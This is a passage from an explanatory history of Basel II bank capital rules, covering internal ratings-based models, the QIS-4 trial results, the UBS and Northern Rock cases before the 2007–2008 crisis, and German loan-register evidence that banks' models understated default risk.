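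Basel II also set limits on banks' estimates. No bank could use a probability of default (PD) below 0.03% for a company, bank or retail borrower. For mortgages, loss given default (LGD) could not fall below 10% during the transition, because house prices move in very long cycles that short records might miss. Banks also had to run stress tests, and to estimate LGD for a downturn if losses would then be worse than usual.

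Before relying on the new figures, a bank had to calculate its requirement under the old and new rules side by side. The foundation approach called for a year of this parallel running. Banks on the advanced approach had two years, though they could take part in an impact study instead in the first. Temporary floors tied to Basel I then limited how far the requirement could fall:

| From the end of | Foundation IRB | Advanced IRB |
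|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 95% of the Basel I amount | Parallel running |
| 2007 | 90% | 90% |
| 2008 | 80% | 80% |

If Basel I required 100 million of capital and a bank's IRB calculation gave 70 million, a 90% floor set the minimum at 90 million. The bank then had to add 12.5 times the 20 million difference, or 250 million, to its RWA. The Committee was prepared to keep the floors beyond 2009 if problems appeared, but it expected floors based on the 1988 rules to become impractical over time. Regulators did not agree on a permanent output floor until after the crisis.

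Basel II depended on how well supervisors could judge a bank's estimates. The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, concluded that the benefits would depend on how well both banks and supervisors carried out their reviews.

### The warnings of 2001

The Basel Committee's *The Internal Ratings-Based Approach* set out the new method for public comment in January 2001. Daníelsson and six colleagues, based mainly at the London School of Economics, responded in May. They agreed that the plan addressed some of Basel I's main defects, but they thought it would make financial crises more likely and urged the Committee to reconsider before it was too late.

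They argued that banks' models treated risk like the weather, even though people's reactions to a market forecast change the outcome. In calm times, banks behave differently from one another and their trades roughly cancel out. In a crisis, banks with similar models may all try to sell the same assets, which drives prices down and raises the models' risk estimates further. They cited October 1998, when the dollar fell from 131 yen to 112 in two days as traders who had borrowed yen to buy dollar assets all tried to close those positions. In simulations by some members of the group, a rule that limited each bank's VaR made price falls larger and longer. It could also cause a market collapse, because the same limit stopped other banks from buying.

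This was a serious argument about trading, but it applied less directly to loans. The currency crash was an example of too many traders making the same bet, not of the effects of a capital rule. The Committee had not allowed banks to use their own portfolio models for loans.

Another criticism applied directly to IRB: capital requirements for loans, like those for trading, would fall in good times and rise in bad ones, so banks would lend too much in a boom and too little in a recession. If a recession leads a bank to raise its PD on the example mortgage from 0.5% to 1%, the requirement rises by 60%. Daníelsson and colleagues considered adjusting requirements over the business cycle but noted that nobody can predict the cycle well.

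The group's other criticism was of a "substantial imbalance in resources" between banks, which had hired teams of statisticians, and the regulators who would have to check their work. Large rich countries might train enough experts to evaluate credit models, which were far more complex than trading models, but poorer countries probably could not.

The Committee's case in the 2004 accord and the explanatory note was that it had allowed for much of this. Estimates of the probability of default were supposed to be averages over many years, estimates of loss given default had to reflect downturns, and the 99.9% confidence level left room for error. Pillar 2 let supervisors demand more capital. The Committee also said that national authorities could add a cruder measure such as a leverage ratio, partly because any measure of risk might be inaccurate. It said it would revise the accord as it learned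 more.

This answered the criticism that the Committee had ignored the problem, but capital requirements still rose and fell with the economic cycle. Even if the PD for each grade is a long-run average, a borrower downgraded in a recession takes on the higher PD of its new grade. US regulators later estimated that requirements for some types of loan could rise or fall by 20% or more over an ordinary cycle. The reply on staffing was even weaker, because all of these protections except the 99.9% confidence level and the leverage ratio needed supervisors who could challenge a bank's figures. Danielsson (2003) repeated the warning that Basel II might increase risk for individual banks and the whole financial system.

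### What the banks contributed to the rules

Supervisors relied on the banks both when writing the rules and when checking the results. The Committee consulted for five years and ran three impact studies, in which banks calculated how the draft rules would affect them. In 2004 it said it had benefited greatly from "frequent interactions with industry participants".

Regulators set the correlations in the formula, but they based those for retail loans partly on banks' own figures. Large international banks supplied their estimates of the capital they needed for such loans, together with the PDs and LGDs behind them. The Committee used its formula to work backwards from these figures to the values of R that would produce similar amounts of capital. It did the same with historical losses from supervisors' databases. The banks' capital estimates, however, came from the kind of internal model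 that the Committee did not yet trust enough to set requirements directly.

If R had been 25% instead of 15%, the mortgage with a PD of 1% would have had a risk weight of 43% instead of 25%.

The Committee considered writing a function to convert an average LGD into one for a downturn, as it had for PDs. It decided that banks' methods were still developing too quickly for a single function to be appropriate, so it asked banks on the advanced approach to make the adjustment themselves.

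Banks also had a direct interest in the outcome. Until the 2003 draft, the Committee had planned to require capital against both expected and unexpected losses. The final accord required it only against unexpected losses, which matched how banks thought about capital. A bank that had set aside too little for expected losses still had to deduct the shortfall from its capital. The Committee acknowledged that removing expected losses from the requirement, together with related changes, tended to reduce the requirement for core capital relative to total capital.

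It is hard to separate the lobbying from the expert advice, because the people who knew most about measuring loan losses worked for banks that would need less capital if the measurements came out low. The Committee rejected the full credit models that banks wanted, but banks that paid for the expensive new systems could expect a lower capital requirement in return. The OCC reported that 19 US institutions expected to spend an average of about $42 million each. Ten of them estimated that they would have spent nearly half of the money on risk management anyway.

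### The trial runs

The third impact study, which began in 2002, had already shown that banks on the most advanced approaches would need less capital than under Basel I, and that the requirement would fall by 6% for the US banks that took part. According to Finextra's *Data quality key to Basel benefits*, regulators also criticised the banks' poor record-keeping.

US regulators ran a fourth study, QIS-4, in late 2004 and 2005, asking 26 institutions to calculate their capital requirements under the advanced approach. The Federal Reserve's *Summary Findings of the Fourth Quantitative Impact Study* (2006) reported that the total requirement fell by 15.5% and the median institution's fell by 26%. For core capital, the median fall was 31%. The table gives the change for some of the main types of lending.

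| Type of lending | Change in total requirement | Median change |
|---|---|---|
| Home mortgages | −61% | −73% |
| Credit lines secured on homes | −74% | −79% |
| Companies, banks and governments | −22% | −30% |
| Credit cards | +66% | +63% |

The fall for loans as a whole was larger than the overall fall, because the new operational risk charge added back about nine percentage points. The study left out the 1.06 scaling factor, which would have reduced the overall fall by at most about five points.

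Individual institutions' overall requirements changed by anything from a 47% fall to a 56% rise. Some of this variation reflected different customers, so the regulators asked several banks to assess the same loans. Donald Powell, chairman of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US deposits, told a Senate committee in *Development of the New Basel Capital Accords* (Powell, 2005) that the banks' risk weights on identical mortgages ranged from 5% to 80%. For a set of large company loans that many of the banks shared, requirements ranged from 30% below one bank's figure to 190% above it. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies concluded that differences in data and methods explained more of the spread than differences in what the banks owned.

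QIS-4 was a trial exercise, and supervisors had not checked the banks' submissions. Many banks lacked the records that the rules would require, only a handful had estimated LGDs for a downturn, and the study took place in good economic times. These conditions could have made the study's capital requirements too low. But most banks had not yet counted the full benefit of collateral and guarantees, and some had chosen cautious figures where they lacked data. In their joint report, the agencies could not determine whether the study overstated or understated what Basel II would eventually require.

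The 26 institutions had predicted credit losses of $43.7 billion for the coming year, about twice what they wrote off in 2004. The predicted losses equalled 1.28% of their loans, compared with an average of 0.93% for 1985–2004. The banks' estimates were therefore cautious by past standards, yet capital requirements had still fallen sharply. Powell concluded that the formulas caused much of the fall and that better data might lower requirements further. Expected losses include some costs that write-offs leave out, but the gap is probably too large for those costs to explain. The comparison cannot show whether losses in the next two decades would resemble those in the last two.

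The FDIC also compared the results with the US leverage ratio, which required core capital of at least 4% of total assets regardless of risk. It calculated how much core capital each institution's banks would need to count as well capitalised under the US risk-based rules. That amount was below the 4% minimum at three of the 26 institutions with Basel I weights and at 17 with Basel II weights. At three of those 17, it was less than 2% of assets. A bank with so little capital could be forced to close under US law, even though by the Basel II formula it had a quarter more than it needed to survive a once-in-a-thousand-years loss.

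Powell told the senators that all the agencies considered the results "unacceptable". Some officials put more weight on the poor data. Wrightson's *Basel II* reports that Mark Olson, a Federal Reserve governor, said in May 2005 that it was understandable that banks might not have their systems ready yet. The agencies had postponed their draft rule in April while they studied the figures, and in September they delayed the start of Basel II in the United States until 2008, as Investment Executive reported. They also planned stricter floors than the Committee's, at 95%, 90% and 85% of the old requirement over three years, and a bank would need its regulator's permission before the floors stopped applying to it.

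Above all, the US agencies kept the leverage ratio. Powell expected it to become the binding requirement for most large US banks. His agency wrote that the 5% ratio US rules required of a well-capitalised bank would make Basel II "essentially" inoperative. The Basel accord contained no leverage ratio and left each country to decide whether to have one.

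## 2004–2008: What banks' requirements did before the crisis

When credit markets seized up in August 2007, few banks anywhere were using Basel II's internal ratings-based approach (IRB) for loans, and no American bank was. The use of internal models for loans under Basel II therefore explains little of why banks had too little capital to survive their losses, although many accounts of the financial crisis blame the accord for letting banks lower their requirements this way. But large banks had been using their own models for trading losses since the late 1990s, and those models produced very low capital requirements for some of the securities that did the most damage.

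### When IRB came into use

Banks could use foundation IRB, and IRB for retail loans such as mortgages, under European Union law from January 2007. Advanced IRB for loans to companies became available a year later, and most large banks waited for it. By 29 August 2007, the UK's regulator, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), had received 27 applications to use IRB, but only four firms were already calculating their capital under Basel II, according to *Basel 2* (Brough, 2007), a presentation by an FSA official. The mortgage lender Alliance & Leicester had started in January, and the much larger Royal Bank of Scotland was due to start in 2008.

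*Basel's Evolution* (Carr, Bailey and Wong, 2016), a paper for the Institute of International Finance, the big banks' global trade association, dates the first use of IRB in Europe, Japan, Canada and Australia to 2008. That is slightly too late for Europe, since the four British firms started earlier. US regulators gave the first approvals only in February 2014, and Bank of America and Wells Fargo got theirs in 2015. Throughout the crisis, American commercial banks were therefore still subject to Basel I weights on their loans and to the leverage ratio that their regulators had insisted on keeping.

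### The long fall in risk weights

Requirements had nevertheless been falling for years relative to banks' assets. Carr and colleagues calculated the average RWA density of Europe's largest banks from their annual reports. The last column shows an 8% capital ratio as a share of total assets at each density.

| Year | RWA density | Capital needed per 100 of assets |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 44.8% | 3.6 |
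| 1998 | 45.0% | 3.6 |
| 2007 | 33.1% | 2.6 |
| 2008 | 28.9% | 2.3 |

Three-quarters of the fall came before 2008. In a chapter of *The Failure of Northern Rock* (Bruni and Llewellyn, 2009), the economist Marco Onado found the same pattern in International Monetary Fund figures. The ten largest listed banks in Europe and the United States doubled their assets in five years to €15 trillion, while their RWA grew more slowly, to about €5 trillion. They reported core capital of 7% to 9% of RWA, about twice the minimum, but this was only 2% to 3% of their total assets. Many large banks were still buying back their own shares in the third quarter of 2007.

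Density also falls when a bank moves into safer assets, so the figures alone don't prove that requirements had become too low. The rules gave banks room to run down capital but didn't force them to. Onado cites Merrill Lynch research that found French, Spanish and Italian banks generally reduced their leverage over the six years before the crisis, while British, Swiss and German banks increased theirs. All of these banks were subject to Basel I and the 1996 trading rule.

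### Mortgage securities in the trading book

UBS, a Swiss bank with a large American trading business, used a great deal of that room. UBS (2008), its report for the second quarter of 2008, gives assets of CHF 2,540 billion and RWA of CHF 378 billion for June 2007, a density of 15%. Its core capital was 12.3% of RWA, which looked very strong, but only 1.8% of total assets. Accounting rules that count derivatives at their gross value exaggerate the contrast, but even allowing for this, UBS had little capital relative to its assets.

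Much of the trouble came from collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs. A CDO is a pool of bonds, in this case mostly backed by US mortgages, which a bank divides into slices and sells. The lowest slice takes the first losses. The top slice, known as super senior, loses money only after all the others have been wiped out, and rating agencies gave it AAA, their highest grade. It paid so little interest that outside investors seldom wanted it. UBS kept the super senior slices of the CDOs it created and bought more from other banks, until it had $50 billion of them. Of that total, $20.8 billion came from third parties, according to UBS's report to shareholders, as quoted in Salmon's *How UBS Lost Money on Super-Senior Bonds*.

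UBS treated these slices as a long-term investment but put them in its trading book, where its value-at-risk (VaR) model determined the capital requirement. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission investigated and reported in *Subprime Crisis* (2008) that, because of their ratings, the positions needed only a small amount of capital under the model, as was normal practice internationally. UBS's staff had equated a AAA rating on a CDO with one on a government or company bond. In a falling market, however, losses can quickly wipe out a CDO's lower slices and leave the top one exposed.

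UBS eventually wrote down a total of $42.8 billion on positions linked to US mortgages and similar debt, including $21.7 billion on its super senior CDOs. Its core capital in June 2007 was worth about $38 billion at the exchange rate of the time.

The same model also misled UBS's own managers. Since the super senior slices barely affected VaR, they did not appear in the main internal risk reports. UBS had bought protection on many of them, and it excluded positions it counted as hedged from the totals senior managers saw. On some of the largest hedges, the protection covered only the first 2% to 4% of losses. On others, the seller was a specialist insurer whose solvency depended on the same kind of security. Senior managers had discussed limiting the growth of the bank's balance sheet since 2005, but they set no firm limit until mid-2007 because they first wanted to shrink it by other means.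 The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found no evidence that anyone had knowingly hidden the danger. Those who built up the positions thought the positions were safe and were considering a request to buy more in the second quarter of 2007.

UBS's lawyers and internal auditors reached much the same view in their April 2008 report to shareholders. They judged the investment bank's dependence on VaR "inappropriate", according to *UBS report lists failures in risk management*. In its next quarterly results, the bank excluded US mortgages from its VaR calculation because it considered VaR an inadequate measure of such illiquid positions. Losses still exceeded VaR on 11 days that quarter, according to *5,500 jobs to go at UBS as losses continue*, when ten such days in a year were enough to put a model in the red zone of the 1996 backtest.

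An internal model was plainly responsible for the low requirement here, but the rulebook might not have done better. Carr and colleagues say that a bank holding mortgage securities outside its trading book might have faced a risk weight of only 20%. On $50 billion, that comes to $800 million of capital. Even the 100% weight for a company loan would have required $4 billion, less than a fifth of the eventual loss.

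A higher capital requirement could have made the trade unattractive. A bank that must hold capital equal to 8% of a position, and wants to earn 20% a year on that capital, has to make 1.6% a year on the position after funding costs. Super senior slices paid far less than that, so they were worth buying only in huge amounts with very little capital behind them.

### The SEC's programme for investment banks

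The five big American investment banks (Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley) were not subject to the Basel rules for commercial banks. Their main regulator was the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervised their broker-dealers, the subsidiaries that traded securities and served customers. Since 1975, the SEC's net capital rule had required a broker-dealer to subtract a fixed percentage of each asset's value when calculating its capital. RealClearMarkets' *The SEC Killed Wall Street On April 28, 2004* (2009) gives examples: 6% for long-dated US government bonds, 15% for shares and 100% for assets the firm could not readily sell.

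The SEC's 2004 rule, *Alternative Net Capital Requirements for Broker-Dealers*, let firms use their own mathematical models to calculate capital deductions for market risk and for the risk that derivatives counterparties would default. Broker-dealers with at least $5 billion of net capital qualified if their parent company accepted SEC supervision. All five investment banks joined. By the end of 2008, Lehman had gone bankrupt, Bear Stearns and Merrill Lynch had sold themselves to commercial banks, and the other two had become bank holding companies.

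A popular but disputed account says that the SEC abolished a limit on leverage and that the five firms then borrowed without restraint. RealClearMarkets makes this argument with the help of Lee Pickard, who helped design the 1975 rule, and the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Alan Blinder have said similar things. The journalist Bethany McLean disputed it in 2012. Naked Capitalism's *Debunking the Myth That an SEC Capital Rule Change Helped Cause the Crisis* (2012) endorses her article and adds that the investment banks' leverage had been as high in 1997 and 1998 as it was just before the crisis. The earlier limit therefore can't have been what prevented such leverage in 2003.

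The popular version also confuses the broker-dealer with the whole group. The old rule applied to the broker-dealer, but the leverage figures people usually quote are for the group, which the SEC had not supervised before 2004. Leverage at the investment banks rose strongly in the years before the crisis, as Onado notes, and the new rule may have contributed by letting models replace fixed deductions. It is hard to say how much, since leverage had reached the same level without the rule.

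Meeting formal capital requirements was not enough to save Bear Stearns. Morris and Shin (2008), in *Financial Regulation in a System Context*, point out that the firm still formally met its capital requirements when its lenders stopped funding it in March 2008.

### Swaps, securitisation and vehicles under Basel I

Banks could also cut their capital requirements without using internal models. The paper by Carr and colleagues is useful on these other methods because the industry benefits from emphasizing Basel I's faults.

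A bank could lower its capital requirement by buying a credit default swap, a contract in which the seller compensates the buyer if a borrower defaults. A bank with a loan of 100 to a blue-chip company needed capital of 8. If it bought a swap on that loan from another bank, the 20% risk weight for banks replaced the 100% weight for companies, and the requirement fell to 1.6, however strong or weak the other bank was. Because swaps cost much less on safe companies than on weak ones, banks had most reason to shed the risk of their best loans and keep that of their worst.

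Securitisation could also reduce the capital that banks needed against mortgages. A mortgage of 100 required capital of 4. If the bank sold it as part of a security and passed on all the risk, its requirement fell to zero, and another bank that bought the security might need only 1.6. The banking system would then need less than half as much capital against the same mortgage.

Banks also set up separate companies, called conduits and structured investment vehicles, to hold mortgage securities off their balance sheets. These vehicles paid for the securities by issuing commercial paper, a form of debt that falls due within days or months, so they had to find new lenders several times a year. To reassure those lenders, the sponsoring bank usually promised to provide the money itself if nobody else would. The 1988 accord required no capital against a promise to lend that ran for a year or less,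 so banks made the promises last 364 days.

These promises came due in the summer of 2007. *Reflections on Northern Rock* (Shin, 2009) describes how the German bank IKB ran into trouble over a vehicle of this kind, and how short-term lending almost stopped on 9 August, when the French bank BNP Paribas closed three funds that had invested in US subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with poor credit records). The zero charge was set by the rules and did not depend on banks' own estimates. Basel II would have replaced it with a small charge.

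### Northern Rock

Northern Rock, a bank in the north-east of England, did have IRB approval when it failed. It began as a building society, a savings and mortgage bank owned by its customers, and became a listed company in 1997. Its assets grew from £17.4 billion in June 1998 to £113.5 billion in June 2007, or about 23% a year. Over the same period, the share of its funding that came from public deposits fell from 60% to 23%. It raised most of the rest in financial markets, largely by selling securities backed by its mortgages.

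Capital lagged even further behind. Deutsche Bank analysts, cited by Onado, put Northern Rock's assets at 58 times its equity, the highest multiple among European banks, which means shareholders had provided about 1.7% of its funding. This was legal under Basel I. About 90% of the bank's assets were home mortgages with a 50% weight, yet its risk-weighted assets (RWA) were only 30% of total assets, because the mortgages it had securitised stayed in its accounts but dropped out of the capital calculation. Subtracting the £45.7 billion of securitised notes from total assets leaves £67.8 billion, and half of that is £33.9 billion, the RWA the bank reported. The exact match is partly a coincidence, since some assets had other weights, but securitisation explains most of the gap between 50% and 30%.

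On 29 June 2007 the FSA approved Northern Rock's risk models. The bank's interim report described how the approval affected its risk-weighted assets and the risk weights on its mortgages. *Northern Rock* (2007), a post on the blog Not a sheep maybe a goat, quotes the report at length.

| | Basel I | Basel II with IRB |
|---|---|---|
| Risk weight on home mortgages | 50% | "mid-teens %" |
| RWA | £33.9 billion | £18.9 billion |
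| RWA density | 30% | 17% |
| Capital needed at 8% of RWA | £2.7 billion | £1.5 billion |

The IRB formula gives a mortgage risk weight of about 16% for a probability of default (PD) of 0.5% and a loss given default of 20%. On 25 July the bank told shareholders that the benefits of Basel II allowed it to raise its interim dividend by 30%, to 14.2 pence a share. It also planned to increase the share of profits it paid out from about 40% to about half, and to return up to £300–400 million of capital over the next three to four years.

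British mortgage models had flaws at the time. In the presentation, which does not name Northern Rock, Brough explained that lenders were supposed to use default rates averaged over good and bad years, but their rating systems relied on recent data. The last UK recession had been more than fifteen years earlier, and some lenders had no record of how borrowers in each of their current grades would have fared in it. Some had tried to correct for this by multiplying recent default rates by a single number. In Brough's example, the recent rate was 2% and the average since the early 1990s was 6%, so the multiplier was three. The FSA doubted that one number could separate the effects of the economy from those of changes in lending standards, but it was willing to let firms use an improved version if they had a plan to meet its standards in full by the end of 2009.

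The size of that correction has a large effect on a mortgage's risk weight. At a loss given default of 20%, raising the probability of default from 2% to 6% raises the risk weight from 39% to 72%.

Northern Rock had almost no subprime loans, but it borrowed from the same lenders as the vehicles that held them. After 9 August those lenders stopped renewing their loans, and on 13 August the bank told the FSA that it was having trouble funding itself. The authorities spent a month looking for a buyer. On the evening of 13 September the BBC reported that Northern Rock had asked the Bank of England for emergency support, and the next day queues formed outside its branches. Withdrawing was sensible, because deposit insurance covered only the first £2,000 in full and 90% of the next £33,000. Depositors withdrew about £3 billion in three days and stopped only when the government guaranteed their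 money. In February 2008, after rejecting two private offers, the government nationalised the bank.

Shin stresses that lenders in financial markets had run on Northern Rock before its depositors did, but out of public view. Between June and December 2007, the bank's wholesale funding, excluding its longer-term securities, fell from £26.7 billion to £11.5 billion. By the end of the year it owed the Bank of England £28.5 billion.

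The dividend was tiny next to those sums. Property Week put its cost at £60 million, which makes the 30% increase worth about £14 million. It was not payable until 26 October, after the run began, and the bank later cancelled it. The bank had also yet to receive most of the capital relief, because Basel II's temporary floors started at 95% of the old requirement. IRB had been in force at Northern Rock for eleven weeks when the run began, so it played no part in the bank's decade of rapid growth on thin capital and short-term borrowing, unless the directors had been counting on the approval well before it came.

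In January 2008, the House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Fifth Report* mainly blamed the directors of Northern Rock for the bank's difficulties and called their business model reckless because it depended on wholesale funding. It also concluded that the FSA had "systematically failed" in its duty to stop the bank from becoming a danger to the financial system.

The FSA's internal auditors were almost as critical, and the CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* (2008) summarises their review. In early 2006 an FSA panel put Northern Rock under the lightest form of supervision and lengthened the gap between its main risk reviews from two years to three. None of the heads of department responsible for the bank met its senior managers during the period under review, from January 2005 to August 2007. Their division was busy with several large takeovers and with preparing for Basel II, so approving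 models competed with supervising banks for staff time. Property Week reported that, according to a fuller version of the review, Northern Rock had breached its capital rules about six months before it collapsed. Since its published ratio at the end of March 2007 was 9.74%, above the 8% minimum, the breach presumably concerned the extra capital that the FSA could demand from an individual bank.

*FSA moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern Rock collapse* (Langton, 2008) reports that Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, accepted that the supervision had been unacceptable but said it was "impossible to judge" whether better work would have changed the outcome. That seems fair about the run, but the IRB approval is harder to defend. Sants and the governor of the Bank of England both told MPs that Northern Rock's loans were of good quality, and in 2007 few borrowers were behind on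 their payments. Professional Adviser's *Northern Rock losses grow £500m* reports that in 2008 the bank had £1.15 billion of bad debts and lost £1.36 billion. The bad debts that year were nearly as large as the £1.2 billion that IRB had taken off the minimum requirement.

The comparison slightly overstates the models' error. The debts included unsecured loans, and interest income should cover some losses in any year. The nationalised bank was also encouraging customers to repay early (National Audit Office, 2009), and those who could get a mortgage elsewhere were probably the safer ones. Even so, by mid-2009 Northern Rock's capital had fallen below its regulatory minimum despite a special waiver.

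### The industry's reply

Carr and colleagues, making the case for the banks, conclude that internal models did not help cause the crisis and might have made it milder if banks had adopted them sooner. They argue that almost no bank used IRB before 2008, so the portfolios that went wrong had been built under Basel I. That accord required the same capital for subprime and prime mortgages, which rewarded banks for lending to weaker borrowers, and it left gaps that banks could exploit without giving up any income. Under IRB, a bank that wants a lower requirement has to make safer loans and accept lower interest on them. The figures seem to support this argument. European density fell by a quarter between 1998 and 2007 under the old rules, then stayed between 30% and 34% for six years under the new ones and reached 34.3% in 2015. Across 39 large banks worldwide, it rose from 40.8% in 2008 to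 47.1% in 2014.

Before 2008, banks other than a handful of early adopters used standard risk weights for loans, so the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach did not cause the losses of American commercial banks. But banks had been using VaR models for their trading books for about a decade, and UBS's low ratio of risk-weighted assets to total assets, 15%, owed a good deal to one. Some of the long decline in this ratio that has been attributed to a crude rulebook therefore came from internal models. The figures for the decline do not separate trading books from loans, so they don't show how large that part was.

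The claim that risk weights rose after adoption depends on the starting point. European density fell by more than four percentage points in 2008, when most of the banks switched to IRB, and Carr and colleagues measure the later rise from that low. Density in 2015 was about one percentage point higher than in 2007. Models were probably not the only reason for the drop, since the value of derivatives on banks' books rose during the panic and made total assets look larger.

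Regulators also tightened several rules after 2008, as Carr and colleagues acknowledge, and some American banks began to report RWA for operational risk. Excluding operational risk, the worldwide rise was from 38.3% to 42.0%. Part of that rise could be due to the recession, since downgrades push up IRB risk weights even if the original estimates were too low. The Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London, made the more basic objection that an average can hide large differences between banks, and that a rise means little unless one knows what the right level was.

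The weakest part of the reply is the suggestion that earlier adoption of Basel II would have softened the crisis. The accord would have required capital against banks' promises to off-balance-sheet vehicles, and a bank that estimated risk honestly under IRB would have needed more capital for a subprime mortgage than for a prime one. But for a bank on IRB, the risk weight on the safest AAA slices of a securitisation was as low as 7%, which would have meant $280 million of capital for UBS's $50 billion. And in QIS-4, the trial run of 2004–2005, American banks' own estimates cut the requirement for home mortgages by 61%. If those banks had adopted IRB on the original timetable, only the leverage ratio and the temporary floors would have stopped many of them from entering the housing crash with less capital than they had.

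## 2007–2018: Tests of whether banks' models understated risk

Risk weights usually fell when a bank won approval to use the internal ratings-based approach (IRB), as they did at Northern Rock. Over the following decade, economists and regulators tested whether the lower weights were right. They compared banks' estimates with later defaults, with other banks' estimates for the same borrowers, and with the interest rates the banks charged.

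### Three reasons for a low risk weight

Suppose two banks each make an unsecured loan to a large company. One estimates a probability of default (PD) of 0.5% and the other 1%. Under foundation IRB, the first loan gets a risk weight of about 70% and the second about 92%. The first bank may simply have a safer customer, in which case Basel II is working as intended. It may have made an honest mistake, perhaps because its records cover few recessions. Or it may have favoured data and methods that gave a low PD so that it could hold less capital.

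Researchers can't tell from a low risk weight alone whether a bank has safer customers, has made an honest error or has understated risk for its own benefit. If two banks give different risk estimates for the same company, a safer customer can't explain the difference. If defaults exceed the estimates year after year, the estimates were too low, whatever the reason. Separating honest errors from self-serving ones is harder. Researchers usually check whether the errors are larger at banks that gain more from them, such as banks close to their minimum capital ratio. But a bank that is short of capital may also have worse data or less capable staff, so this check can mislead.

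### The German loan register

The most detailed study comes from Germany, where the central bank keeps a register of large loans. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) used the register's data on corporate loans of at least €1.5 million. Their sample included 1,603 banks, 45 of which adopted IRB from 2007 onwards. Those 45 were mostly very large and accounted for about half of the loans.

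A German bank had to move its loans to IRB in stages. It gave its supervisor a plan for moving whole portfolios, normally over five years, and the supervisor had to approve the model for each one. The bank could not pick individual loans for IRB or return a portfolio to the standardised approach. Until its model was approved, a portfolio stayed under that approach, which gave nearly every unsecured company loan a risk weight of 100%. The bank still had to report PDs for these loans because the supervisor needed them to judge the model. In the same year, therefore, a bank's PD estimates determined its capital requirement for some loans but not for others.

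Behn and colleagues used register data from the 45 banks, with 237,985 yearly observations of IRB loans and 59,000 of loans still awaiting approval. The table compares the average PD with the share of borrowers who defaulted within the following year.

| Year | IRB: predicted | IRB: actual | Awaiting approval: predicted | Awaiting approval: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 1.53% | 3.05% | 2.65% | 2.57% |
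| 2009 | 1.93% | 2.89% | 2.92% | 2.48% |
| 2010 | 1.99% | 2.30% | 2.64% | 1.73% |
| 2011 | 1.74% | 2.51% | 2.39% | 1.88% |
| 2012 | 1.60% | 2.13% | 2.37% | 1.93% |

Defaults on IRB loans exceeded the prediction in all five years. A recession could explain this in 2008 and 2009, since a PD is supposed to be an average over good years and bad. But the German economy was recovering from the spring of 2009, when such an average should be too high. Five years is still a short test, but there is stronger evidence from the loans awaiting approval at the same banks, which went through the same recession and defaulted no more often than predicted.

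The approved models were slightly better than the unapproved ones at telling which borrowers would default, but their estimates of default risk were too low overall.

### Two estimates for one company

Companies in the IRB portfolios might have differed from the others in a way that made their defaults harder to foresee. Behn and colleagues therefore looked at companies that each borrowed from two of the 45 banks, where one bank had moved its loan to IRB and the other had not yet done so. Both banks were estimating the same probability of default, because German loan contracts generally put a company in default on all its loans if it defaults on one.

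In 50,798 observations of this kind, the probability of default (PD) was 22% to 29% lower where it determined the capital requirement than where it did not. The 22% figure also allows for a bank's estimates being generally high or low in a given year. The median PD was 0.38%. If that was 22% to 29% too low, the capital required for an unsecured loan of 100 should have been 5.9 to 6.1 instead of 5.2.

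This comparison cannot show which of the two banks was right. A bank seeking approval has a reason to submit cautious figures, so the PDs on loans awaiting approval may have been too high. If that were the main explanation, banks should have cut their PDs after approval, but Behn and colleagues found no significant change for loans that moved to IRB during the period.

The error arose largely in new lending. The gap between defaults and predictions was larger for IRB loans made in 2007, the first year of Basel II, than for those made in 2006, by about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and 1 point in 2010. Loans outside IRB showed no such difference between those made in 2006 and those made in 2007. One would expect a bank hiding optimism from its supervisor to do so in new loans, because the supervisor could easily spot a sudden cut in an existing customer's PD but had nothing to compare a new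 customer's with. Banks needed permission to change an approved model, but some of its inputs, such as the quality of a company's management, were matters of judgement, and a loan officer could leave out bad news.

### The safest loans and the weakest banks

Under the IRB formula, a small reduction in PD lowers the risk weight far more when the PD is already low. For a company loan, cutting the PD from 0.10% to 0.05% lowers the risk weight from 30% to 20%, while cutting it from 2% to 1.95% barely changes the weight. If banks were deliberately underestimating PDs to reduce their capital requirements, the largest errors should be on the loans they rated safest.

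Behn and colleagues found this when they divided the IRB loans into four equal groups by reported PD. The last two columns give the capital required against the unsecured part of the loans, calculated first from the banks' PDs and then from actual default rates.

| Reported PD | Actual defaults ÷ predicted | Unsecured lending (€ billion) | Capital, reported PDs (€ billion) | Capital, actual defaults (€ billion) |
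|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | almost 10 | 580 | 10.8 | 35.1 |
| 0.1–0.4% | 4.5 | 147 | 5.8 | 11.5 |
| 0.4–1.1% | 2.7 | 121 | 8.0 | 11.4 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | 156 | 21.1 | 22.3 |
| All | | 1,003 | 45.6 | 80.3 |

On this estimate, the banks needed €34.7 billion more capital, an increase of 76%. That is probably too high, partly because the calculation treats the default rate over five years that began with a recession as the long-run average. Also, some loans have low estimates only because of random error, so the group with the lowest estimates will default more often than predicted even if the model is right on average. But random error should also make the group with the highest estimates default less often than predicted. Those loans defaulted 1.2 times as often as predicted, so random error can't be the whole explanation.

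Banks with less capital also reported lower PDs for the same company in the same year, by about 2% for each percentage point of capital ratio. Defaults were well above predictions at banks with ratios below 9.9% and below predictions at banks with ratios above 16.7%. Banks that depended more on interest income, and so had more to gain from lower requirements on loans, also reported lower PDs. The largest banks, however, reported somewhat higher PDs than the smaller IRB banks, even though they could best afford experts in reducing capital requirements.

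### What the interest rates suggest

A bank that believes a loan is risky will charge more for it, even if it tells its supervisor that the loan is safe. The German register does not record interest rates, so Behn and colleagues worked them out for 11,759 observations from repayment patterns and companies' total interest payments. The average rate was 8.8% on IRB loans and 7.9% on loans whose risk models were still awaiting approval. When the same company borrowed under both approaches in the same year, it paid 1 to 2 percentage points more on the IRB loan.

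Behn and colleagues infer that banks knew about the risk and left it out of their reports. Supervisors could not compare the reports with the interest rates, because they did not see the rates.

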